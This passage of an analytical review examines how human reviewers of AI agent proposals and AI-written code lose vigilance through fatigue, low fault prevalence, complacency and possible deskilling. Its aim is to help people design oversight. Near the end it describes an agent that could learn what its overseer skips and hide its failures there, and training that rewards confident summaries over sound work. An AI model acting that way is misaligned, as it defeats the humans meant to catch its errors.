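Andersson and colleagues tested whether nurses became more cautious or more reliant on habit. They had no record of which ratings were right, so they could not test whether nurses became worse at telling urgent callers from the rest, which could happen without either of those changes. The nurses' work also differs from most review of AI proposals. A nurse takes about 21 calls in a shift, talks to a different person each time and has software to guide the questions. Someone who reads 200 nearly identical command prompts has far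 less to keep them attentive.

Their criticism of earlier research still applies to claims about AI review. Researchers have counted very different decisions as the easy choice for a tired person: refusing parole, prescribing antibiotics, recommending less surgery and rating callers as more urgent. Almost any trend over a day can fit the theory if the researcher decides afterwards which option was easy. For permission prompts, the easy option is clear in advance, but anyone testing the theory should still write down the prediction first.

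Financial forecasts can eventually be checked against the true figures, so researchers can measure whether accuracy falls and not just whether decisions change. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which analysts were less accurate, and relied more on rules of thumb, the more forecasts they had issued that day. However, the busiest days may also have the most confusing news, so the number of forecasts may not be the whole cause.

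### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often?

Alerts in hospital software are the closest medical equivalent of permission prompts. When a doctor orders a drug or opens a patient's record, a message may warn of a dangerous combination or recommend a test. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. It points out that "alert fatigue" can mean either that clinicians get too many alerts at once to sort the useful from the useless (overload), or that they stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often (desensitisation).

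If overload is the problem, a clinician should be less likely to respond to alerts on a crowded visit, even new ones, and should recover as soon as the crowding ends. If desensitisation is the problem, the clinician should ignore a familiar alert even when it is the only one on the screen. Showing fewer alerts at a time would help with overload, and changing or retiring old alerts would help with desensitisation.

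Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations on three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians around New York. The records contained about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference to the share of reminders they accepted. But with each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Both results held after adjustment for how ill the patients were and for other differences between clinicians.

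If adding a reminder really has this effect, adding more soon stops increasing the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 60 per 100 visits. With a fourth reminder per visit, the rate falls to 14% and the clinician accepts 56. But the analysis compares different clinicians and doesn't follow each one from visits with few reminders to visits with many. Clinicians who get many reminders may differ from the others in ways the records don't show. Those who got more drug alerts accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain if every interruption adds to the same overload.

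Clinicians may have good reason to accept repeated alerts less often. A patient who refused a flu vaccine in October will probably refuse it in November, so a doctor who dismisses the second reminder may still be paying attention. Ancker and colleagues recorded whether clinicians accepted each alert, but not whether accepting it was right. One participant in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that the alerts in their system were too ineffective to rely on, "so there's no fatigue involved". A high override rate could therefore reflect either inattention or good judgement, as could a high approval rate.

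To test desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no decline in acceptance over the following months. The test covered only 46 clinicians, and monthly averages would hide a drop in the first few days. They also cite a study with the opposite result, in which doctors' response to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Acceptance of the reminders had less room to fall, since the typical clinician accepted only about a fifth of them from the start. Acceptance of drug alerts was even lower, at under 1%, so those records could hardly show fatigue of either kind.

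## How much code can a person review before more defects slip through?

Programmers have exact limits on how much to review, which moderators, judges and doctors mostly lack. SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* advises developers to read no more than 400 lines of code at a time, at under 500 lines an hour, for at most 60 minutes. *Modern Code Review*, an online textbook, gives much the same limits and adds that reviewers find almost no further defects after roughly an hour. A team could apply these limits to AI-written code now. There is some support for the advice to read slowly, but hardly any data to support the time limit.

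### The study at Cisco

The limits go back to a study that SmartBear, which sells code review software, ran at the technology company Cisco and finished in 2006. SmartBear's own summary on AgileConnection, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, reports that 50 developers spent ten months reviewing every change to a conferencing product before it entered the shared code. Their 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, and SmartBear's software recorded how long the reviews took.

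The main measure was defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines of code. It fell steeply in reviews of more than 200 lines. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post about the full write-up, reports that density was also below average in 87% of cases where reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour. SmartBear concluded that reviewers miss more defects when they read too much at once or too fast.

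The defect logs were not reliable enough to use, so the researchers picked 300 reviews at random and read the discussions. They counted a defect whenever a review led to a change that would not otherwise have happened, so a misleading code comment counted as much as a security hole. They found no defects in 61% of the sample, leaving only about 117 reviews with any. SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that reviewers are extra careful with risky code and call out "every little thing". A high defect density can therefore also mean that reviewers looked harder.

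Defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines, depends on how many defects the code contains as well as how many the reviewer notices, and nobody at Cisco knew how many it contained. Suppose a 200-line change contains 10 defects and the reviewer finds 5, while an 800-line change contains 12 and the reviewer finds 10. The small change has the higher density, 25 compared with 12.5, even though the reviewer missed half of its defects and only a sixth of those in the large change. Large changes might well contain fewer defects per line, for example if much of the code has only moved from one file to another.

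SmartBear interpreted low defect density in opposite ways. In large reviews, it took low density as a sign that reviewers were missing defects. In the 15% or so of reviews where the author had annotated the code beforehand, reviewers also found hardly any defects, but SmartBear concluded that the authors had already removed them. It then read 300 of these reviews to check, and found that reviewers often argued with the author's notes. This suggests that the reviewers were paying attention, but doesn't show how many defects they missed.

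Finding defects may slow reviewers down, which could partly explain the link between speed and defects found. A reviewer who finds a defect has to describe it and perhaps discuss it, so faulty code takes longer to review even if the person reads every line at the same pace. The findings are also hard to reconcile with each other. Neither reading speed nor the number of defects found per hour seemed to depend on the size of the change. If so, the number of defects found per line shouldn't have depended on it either.

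SmartBear still says that a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should find 70% to 90% of the defects. The Cisco data can't support a percentage like this, because calculating it would require knowing how many defects the reviewers missed.

### Where does the one-hour limit come from?

The one-hour limit in the AgileConnection article doesn't follow from the two limits the company derived it from, which were that nobody should review more than 400 lines at once or faster than 400 lines an hour. A developer who reads 400 lines at the maximum speed takes exactly an hour, and one who reads more slowly takes longer, so an hour is the *shortest* acceptable time for a review of the maximum size.

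The article adds that performance in any concentrated work is generally known to drop after 60 to 90 minutes, and the full write-up says that detection rates "plummet" after that time. But neither the article nor the detailed account in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* gives a count of defects by minute. A sharp drop after the first hour would also fit poorly with the study's claim that reviewers found defects at a steady hourly rate whatever the circumstances.

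A chapter of *Making Software* (Oram and Wilson, 2010) does include data on time, but from another experiment. A graph credited to Dunsmore shows people finding about one defect every ten minutes for an hour and then slowing down abruptly. The experiment seems to be one from Dunsmore's doctoral thesis, *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (2002). He gave each of 47 computer science students one of two versions of about 200 lines of code containing ten defects, and the students recorded when they found each defect.

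Ten defects are too few to show that people get tired. A student who finds one every ten minutes has found six after an hour, and the remaining four are probably the hardest. On average, the students found between six and seven of the ten in the whole session, and each version had one defect that nobody found. Running out of defects they could find would explain why the students slowed down after an hour. They may have been tired too, but to show that, an experimenter would have to give them new code after an hour and compare them with students who were just starting.

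Stopping after an hour may still be sensible, but these studies give no reason to prefer that limit to 40 minutes or two hours.

### Slower reading in formal inspections

Older research recommends much slower reading for formal inspections, in which several people study a document and usually meet to go through its defects. Dunsmore lists maximum hourly rates of 125 statements from Fagan, about 90 lines from Gilb and Graham, and 200 lines from Weller, who had data on over 400 inspections. SmartBear's upper limit is at least two and a half times each of these rates.

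NASA's inspection guidelines included a recommended range of pages per hour and a two-hour limit on meetings. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) uses records of 2,529 inspections to compare teams that followed each guideline with teams that did not. The table gives the average number of defects found, with the number of inspections in brackets.

| Guideline | Followed | Not followed |
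|---|---|---|
| Pages per hour, up to 1994 | 15.6 (115) | 7.4 (355) |
| Pages per hour, from 1995 | 4.4 (23) | 4.1 (134) |
| Meeting under two hours, all years | 7.1 (644) | 23.6 (36) |

In the older data, teams that kept to the recommended pace found twice as many defects as other teams. In the newer data they did no better, although only 23 inspections followed the guideline. Over all years, these teams found more defects per page but fewer per hour of work, so careful reading seems to find more defects but takes more time per defect. The comparison is a rough test of speed because it groups teams that read too fast with teams that read too slowly.

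Teams found over three times as many defects in meetings of more than two hours as in shorter ones, the opposite of what the guideline implies. A document full of defects takes longer to discuss, so the defects may have caused the long meetings, which probably didn't make people sharper. Some teams had also spread an inspection over several meetings and recorded only the total time. Shull and Seaman discarded totals above four hours, but a three-hour total could still mean two short sittings, so we can't tell from the records how people perform in the third hour of a sitting.

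### Do reviewers pay less attention to later files?

Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained a defect, but the researchers did not tell participants this. One defect was a condition that overlooked a borderline case, and the other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program run instructions it should have skipped. The researchers randomized which defect came first.

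| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the borderline-case defect were 64% lower when its file came last. The missing "break" was also found less often when its file came last, but that difference could be due to chance. Every participant saw one defect in the first file and the other in the last, so the two results can be combined. Thirty-four people found only the defect in the first file, 16 found only the one in the last, and the rest found both or neither. A split this uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

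The whole change was under 300 lines, well within SmartBear's limit, yet the first file was on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Attention can therefore drop even during a review of the recommended size. Tiredness is only one possible reason. Participants may have used the first file to work out what the program was for, or decided by the fifth that they had done enough. Afterwards, roughly three quarters of them said position had made no difference to whether they found each defect.

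Comments on real projects show a similar pattern. On sites such as GitHub, contributors submit changes as "pull requests", which other people review before adding them to the project. Fregnan and colleagues collected 219,476 pull requests and found that files appearing later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after adjusting for the size of the changes and whether the file was a test.

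It is less clear whether more defects get through at the end of a real review. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) checked whether the next change to each file in 330,343 pull requests was a bug fix. The next change was a bug fix for 56.7% of files listed first and 61.5% of those listed 30th, and the correlation with position was only 0.02. The measure is crude because it counts more than half of all files as faulty, and alphabetical order may put different kinds of files at the end.

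Rahman and colleagues also found that each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds of any one file getting a comment by 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would cut the odds by 60%. But more than 60% of the files in pull requests of two or three files later needed a bug fix, compared with 35% in those of ten files.

Large changes can be hard to review even for a rested reviewer, who may not be able to hold all the relevant parts of the code in mind at once. *Working Memory, Code Ordering and Code Review Performance*, an experiment with 50 developers, reports that people with more working memory were better at finding defects that involve several separate parts of the code.

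### Do people who have done many reviews catch less?

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that let one through, all from the open-source operating system Chromium OS. The more reviews a person had already done on the project, the less likely they were to catch the defect, with an odds ratio of 0.99. If that ratio applies to each additional review, someone with 100 more reviews behind them would have about 63% lower odds of catching a defect. Because 0.99 is rounded, the drop could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%.

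Paul and colleagues suggest that frequent reviewers may become less cautious, which they call review fatigue, or may have less time for each review. They add that spotting security defects may take skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. The data can't show which explanation is right, because the review count covers a reviewer's whole history on the project, and someone with 500 past reviews may have done only one that day.

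Experienced reviewers may also get the harder code. The statistical model did not adjust for the type of defect, even though reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous but only 9 of 81 failures to check input properly. The model also left out how much code the reviewer had written, because people who review a lot tend to write a lot too. The result could reflect coding experience as much as reviewing experience.

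By contrast, reviewers who had done a larger share of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch the defect, which is hard to explain if reviewing simply wears people out. A team worried about missed defects could start by sending changes to reviewers who know the files.

### How has AI changed the amount of code to review?

Many reviewers now have far more code to read. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's figure that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the amount of code regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

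The evidence on whether people still review all this code is mixed. Faros AI, which sells analytics about developers' work, compared periods of low and high AI use in the same organisations. In the periods of high use, the median time in review was more than five times as long, and people merged 31.3% more pull requests without review. The longer times probably include a lot of waiting, so they don't show that people spent five times as long reading.

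Public projects appear to be doing better at review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent-written pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written ones. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agent-written pull requests are merged faster than human-written ones but differ very little overall in the number of files changed or comments received.

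A recorded review may still be shallow. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that by June 2026, the rate of comments on pull requests had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for those with traces of AI and to 46% for those without. Reviewers may be looking less closely or becoming more lenient towards AI-written changes, but the code may also have improved. Some developers also now review changes inside their conversation with the agent, which leaves no comments on the pull request. Less than 30% of pull requests from the people who submitted the most code were reviewed, compared with about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI.

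AI reviewers don't seem to have solved the problem of volume. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that after projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, people submitted about 8% more pull requests and bots about 5% more. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that using AI for review eliminates developers' difficulty keeping up. This may be partly because developers turn to AI when they have too much to review.

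### How many changes fit into two hours a day?

A developer who reviews code for two hours a day at 400 lines an hour can review 800 lines a day. The table shows how many AI-written changes the developer can review at that rate, and how many at the slower rates from inspection research.

| Reading rate | Lines in two hours | Changes of 50 lines | Changes of 200 lines | Changes of 800 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
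| 400 lines an hour | 800 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 200 lines an hour | 400 | 8 | 2 | Half of one |
| 90 lines an hour | 180 | 3 to 4 | Just under 1 | Less than a quarter of one |

These are upper estimates, because they leave no time for running the code, writing comments or checking the corrected version.

Suppose each developer submits 200 lines of code a day. At 400 lines an hour, a colleague needs half an hour to review one person's work, so a reviewer with two hours can cover four people. If each developer starts submitting 183% more code, that becomes 566 lines and 85 minutes of review per person, and two hours is no longer enough for even two people. The team could add reviewers or let low-risk changes through automatically. Otherwise, to cover all four people in two hours, the reviewer would have to read more than 1,100 lines an hour. According to SmartBear's summary in AgileConnection, a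 reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

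## Why do people check less when an AI is usually right?

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, even if they have plenty of time to look. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It matters for AI review because faults become rarer as AI systems improve.

### Searching luggage for rare targets

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Each image stayed on screen until the volunteer answered, unlike the brief signals in most vigilance experiments. Volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

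These experiments take a long time because, at a prevalence of 1% or 2%, even 2,000 images contain only 20 to 40 targets. Wolfe (2016) explains in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that misses became more common and false alarms less common at low prevalence, which suggests a stricter criterion for reporting a target.

When Wolfe and Van Wert later put a target in 98% of the images, volunteers made more false alarms and became very slow to declare an image empty. In another experiment, they raised and lowered the prevalence in waves over 1,000 images. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), the criterion changed with the prevalence but discrimination did not. The criterion is only part of the explanation, because people also answer "no target" faster when targets are rare, so they probably give up some searches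 too soon.

*False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) suggests that the criterion moves because people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2.1, like the fresh reviewer in the first example, does this over 1,000 proposals. If 500 are faulty, the reviewer misses 73 faults and wrongly rejects 73 sound proposals. If only 20 are faulty, the reviewer makes about 11 of each error. That is far fewer mistakes in total, but the reviewer misses 57% of the faults instead of 15%.

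Experts also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. The miss rate was about 30% in normal work, more than double the rate in the session. Wolfe suggests that low prevalence might cause half of the misses in screening. This assumes that no other difference between the session and normal work mattered, but radiologists may have flagged cases more freely in the session because a false alarm there didn't send anyone for further examination.

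Some kinds of target are also rarer than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. If the result carries over to AI review, a developer who regularly catches clumsy code could still miss the one command in a thousand that deletes a database.

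### Reviewers who never learn what they missed

In many of these experiments, people learned after each answer whether they were right. Reviewers of AI proposals rarely get such feedback, and without it, the rarity of errors can have the opposite effect.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range, but only 10% of the next 400 did. Once blue dots were rare, people who got feedback became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue, and people who got none became more willing. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback notice how many of their errors are false alarms, while people without it notice only that they are saying "blue" less often and try to compensate.

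The same may be true of visual search. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of the displays. When targets were rare, people who got feedback missed more of them, while those who got none made more false alarms but showed no reliable change in misses.

However, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) used a similar search without feedback and found that people did miss targets more often when they were rare. Targets appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other, and everyone searched 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, participants were asked whether they had been thinking about something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses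 mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The researchers couldn't control when people's minds wandered, so the evidence for a causal link is indirect. The rarer targets may explain why the result differs from Cox's, since long runs of displays without a target give the mind more opportunity to wander.

Wandering attention is probably the bigger concern for someone who approves hundreds of harmless commands, where faults are much rarer than one in ten. This person also gets little feedback, and most of it is about wrong rejections. Those are obvious almost at once, because the agent stalls or explains why it needed the command, while a missed fault may be discovered weeks later or never. This gives the reviewer a reason to reject less. In the 2012 study, people found more of the rare targets after receiving false feedback about how many they had missed, so people's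 beliefs about their own misses seem to matter.

### Relying on a machine that has been reliable

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even when no machine is helping them. A person supervising an automated system may also stop checking because the system has usually been right, which is called automation complacency.

In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants completed four 30-minute sessions in a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. For some participants, the system's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability detected far fewer of the automation's failures than people with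 changing reliability. But when monitoring the engine was their only task, participants detected failures very well, however reliable the automation was.

In this experiment, therefore, people became complacent only when they had something else to do. They seem to have shifted their attention to the manual tasks and left the machine to monitor the engine. A developer who writes emails while an agent works is in much the same position, but someone hired only to check proposals may not be. Boredom could still make that person careless, as it does in other long monitoring tasks.

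In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman studied a more realistic case, in which the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. More people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. Of the laboratory studies, this is the most similar to Anthropic's experiment, where testers saw one dangerous command and blocked it less often when it came late in a session.

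### Can a more accurate AI do more harm?

The number of faults that get through is the number of faulty proposals multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. When an AI system improves, it makes fewer faulty proposals, but the reviewer may miss a larger share of them. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 proposals.

| AI system | Faulty proposals | Detection rate | Faults that get through |
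|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 80% | 100 |
| Much better | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Slightly better | 400 | 70% | 120 |

With the much better system, the reviewer misses half of the faults instead of a fifth, but only a quarter as many get through. If all faults are equally harmful, total harm falls by 75%. Even a reviewer who approved everything would let through only 50 faults, half as many as before. If a reviewer starts out missing a fifth of the faults, removing more than four fifths of all faults reduces the number that get through, even if the reviewer stops checking.

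There is no such guarantee when the improvement is small. In the last row, the AI makes a fifth fewer errors, but the reviewer relaxes enough to let through more faults than before. A change in prevalence alone seems unlikely to cause such a large drop in detection, since 4% faulty feels much like 5%. The drop is more plausible if the company announces that the new model is safer, or gives the reviewer more to do at the same time.

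The severity of the remaining faults matters too. Suppose 10 of the original 500 faults are severe, each severe fault does as much harm as 100 minor ones, and the much better system removes only minor faults. Before the improvement, 98 minor and 2 severe faults get through, which together do as much harm as 298 minor faults. Afterwards, 20 minor and 5 severe faults get through, which do as much harm as 520. A company that counted only faults would see a drop from 100 to 25, even though the harm rose by about three quarters.

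### How 400 code reviewers changed with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides field evidence on how people change as they review more AI work. It uses public records of pull requests that coding agents submitted to GitHub projects, and follows the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of them. These people made 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The study divides the reviews into ten stages of experience, based on how many each person had already done.

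| Measure | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. This rise is smaller because a gradual trend always looks smaller between two halves than between its two ends. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and did not change for the rest.

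Reviewers can also comment without giving a verdict, and the share of reviews with no verdict fell from about 61% to 52%. That decline accounts for more of the rise in approvals than the drop in requests for changes does. Some reviewers may simply have become more willing to give a verdict.

The median time from a pull request's opening to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of people's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. Most of that was probably waiting time, and Yu and colleagues suggest reviewers had built up a backlog or were putting off routine agent work.

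Approval rates rose for agents' changes but fell for human-written ones. In January 2025, 30.7% of people's reviews of agents' changes were approvals, compared with 37.8% for human-written changes in the same projects. By June, the rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents' changes. These figures pool all the reviewers in each month, so the mix of reviewers could have changed along with the code. Only 26 people had reviewed enough agent changes in both periods to be tracked individually.

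The study did not measure whether the agents' code improved. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and if their later changes contained fewer faults, reviewers should have approved more of them. The changes stayed about the same size, but changes of the same size can differ in quality. Better agents would also explain why approvals rose for agents' changes but not for people's.

Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time by estimating both for each reviewer. A reviewer's number of past reviews predicted approval better than the date did, which is some evidence against the idea that the agents simply improved. But each reviewer's count rises as time passes, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate.

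The researchers consider habituation the best explanation, mainly because people whose approvals rose more also tended to cut their comments more (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that someone with well-founded and growing trust would approve more but inspect just as deeply. This is the weakest step in the argument, because people mostly comment on a line when they want something changed. A reviewer who finds less to object to will approve more and comment less, even after reading every line, so comment counts can't show whether anyone stopped reading. It is also reasonable to inspect a reliable colleague's work less closely.

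### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports a more encouraging pattern among users of Claude Code. New users let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session, users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one continuous stretch of work by the agent).

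Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong. If so, fewer individual checks don't mean that nobody is supervising.

The rise in interruptions may partly follow from the rise in automatic approval. Users who approve each step can stop the agent by rejecting the next prompt, but once they turn the prompts off, they can stop it only by interrupting. Experienced users may therefore object as often as before, but by interrupting instead of rejecting prompts. Anthropic adds that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time steered new users towards approving each action.

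Most interruptions aren't attempts to prevent harm, either. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in the largest group (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have stopped a damaging action, but the categories don't show how many.

The figures also leave it unclear how much any individual changed. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much they changed.

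Real coding sessions from another source also show users correcting their agents. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code they left to the agent, and pushed back after roughly 46% of their prompts. They pushed back at about the same rate even when the agent wrote all the code. But people can readily complain about results they don't like and still miss a dangerous command along the way.

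### Is it trust or habit?

Checking less can be the right decision. Signal detection theory gives a rule for how much evidence a reviewer should want before rejecting a proposal. If p is the share of proposals that are faulty, the reviewer keeps total harm lowest by rejecting a proposal whenever the impression it gives is at least this many times as likely to come from a faulty proposal as from a sound one:

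(1 − p) ÷ p × (harm of a wrong rejection ÷ harm of a missed fault)

Suppose a missed fault does 19 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. When 5% of proposals are faulty, the formula gives 1, and a reviewer with a d′ of 2.1 should catch 85% of the faults and wrongly reject 15% of the sound proposals. When 0.5% are faulty, the formula gives about 10, and the same reviewer should catch only 47% of the faults but wrongly reject only 1.5% of the sound proposals. So a perfectly rational reviewer would catch a much smaller share of the faults as the AI improved.

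If a missed fault did 199 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the reviewer should still be catching 85% of faults when only 0.5% of proposals are faulty. How much trust is reasonable therefore depends on the harm a missed fault could do. Someone with reasonable trust would approve changes to a code comment with little checking but still read every command that deletes files, whereas habit makes people less careful about both.

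The rule also requires the reviewer to know how often the AI is wrong, which reviewers usually estimate from the faults they notice. If 5% of proposals are faulty and a reviewer catches 60% of the faults, the AI seems to be wrong 3% of the time. If the reviewer then relaxes and catches only 30%, it seems to be wrong 1.5% of the time, which looks like a good reason to relax further. A reviewer can therefore respond sensibly to what they have seen and still trust the AI too much.

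Anthropic's own staff provide an example that looks more like reasonable trust. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This example at least includes a measure of how good the work was, but Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded, so a hidden fault could count as a success.

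To tell trust from habit in records like those of Yu and colleagues, researchers would most need to measure the quality of the changes. Experts could examine a random sample of early and late changes, including approved ones, without knowing when each was submitted or what the first reviewer decided. The extra approvals would be justified if a smaller share of changes were faulty and reviewers still caught faults at the same rate. They would not be justified if the share of faulty changes stayed the same and reviewers caught fewer of them. If both the share of faulty changes and the detection rate fell, researchers could use the formula above to judge whether reviewers had relaxed too far, given how harmful the faults were.

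Researchers could also use logs of which files a reviewer opened, and for how long, to check whether reading time fell only for routine changes or for risky ones as well. A reviewer whose trust rests on the agent's record should check more carefully after finding a serious fault or when an unfamiliar agent takes over, while one acting from habit would be slower to adjust. Researchers could measure detection directly by planting test items with known faults.

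The existing evidence doesn't settle the question for code review. The case for habit is stronger for permission prompts. Anthropic's testers approved most of the commands that the company describes as clearly dangerous, and a good record on harmless commands doesn't justify approving a dangerous one, at least on a system that matters to the user.

### Do reviewers lose the skill to catch faults?

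Complacent reviewers miss faults they could catch because they don't look for them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged use of AI also leaves people less able to recognise faults when they do look. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when they have to step in.

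Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer." Someone who lets an agent write their code spends less time finding evidence, weighing alternatives and working out why something fails, and reviewing requires the same skills. People who start a new kind of work with an agent may never learn them.

They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of what the systems do. If tired or deskilled reviewers approve confident summaries without checking them, training could favour confident summaries over sound work. An agent that could predict what its overseer won't inspect might even confine its failures to those places. The remaining faults would then be the ones people are worst at finding, so the miss rate would rise further even if faults stayed just as common.

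The evidence that people lose skill is weaker than the evidence that they become complacent. The paper is a position statement that relies on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. Much of that research shows that people rely on AI too readily or take shortcuts while using it. For instance, experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. They failed to check, and might have found the fault if they had looked. Another example is an experienced developer using an agent in an unfamiliar programming language, who lacks a skill but hasn't lost one.

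Mitchell and colleagues also cite recordings of brain activity that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they call this initial evidence. People who hand over part of a task will probably think less during it, but that doesn't show they would think less well the next day without the model. Other support comes from users who report finding it hard to stay engaged, which could reflect boredom as easily as lost ability.

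They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is unfolding. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a good argument that supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but it doesn't show that people get worse at supervising as they do more of it.

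Part of the argument fits what is known about code review. In the study of security defects in Chromium OS, reviewers who had done more of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch the defect. If agents write most of the code and people only skim it, fewer reviewers will know any file that well, even if their general ability is unchanged.

A direct test of skill loss would measure how well people find faults without AI, before and after several months of heavy AI use, and compare them with similar people who kept doing part of the work by hand. People who have lost skill should be worse at telling faulty work from sound work even when they are rested, motivated and warned that faults are common. If those conditions restored their performance, complacency would be the better explanation.

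## How many AI proposals should be sent to a person?

When a person has to approve everything an AI agent does, each check uses up some of the attention that later checks need. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) presents a model in which a person who sees every proposal stops fewer dangerous ones than a person who sees only some.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

The model gives the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous proposal after ℓ reviews:

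r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

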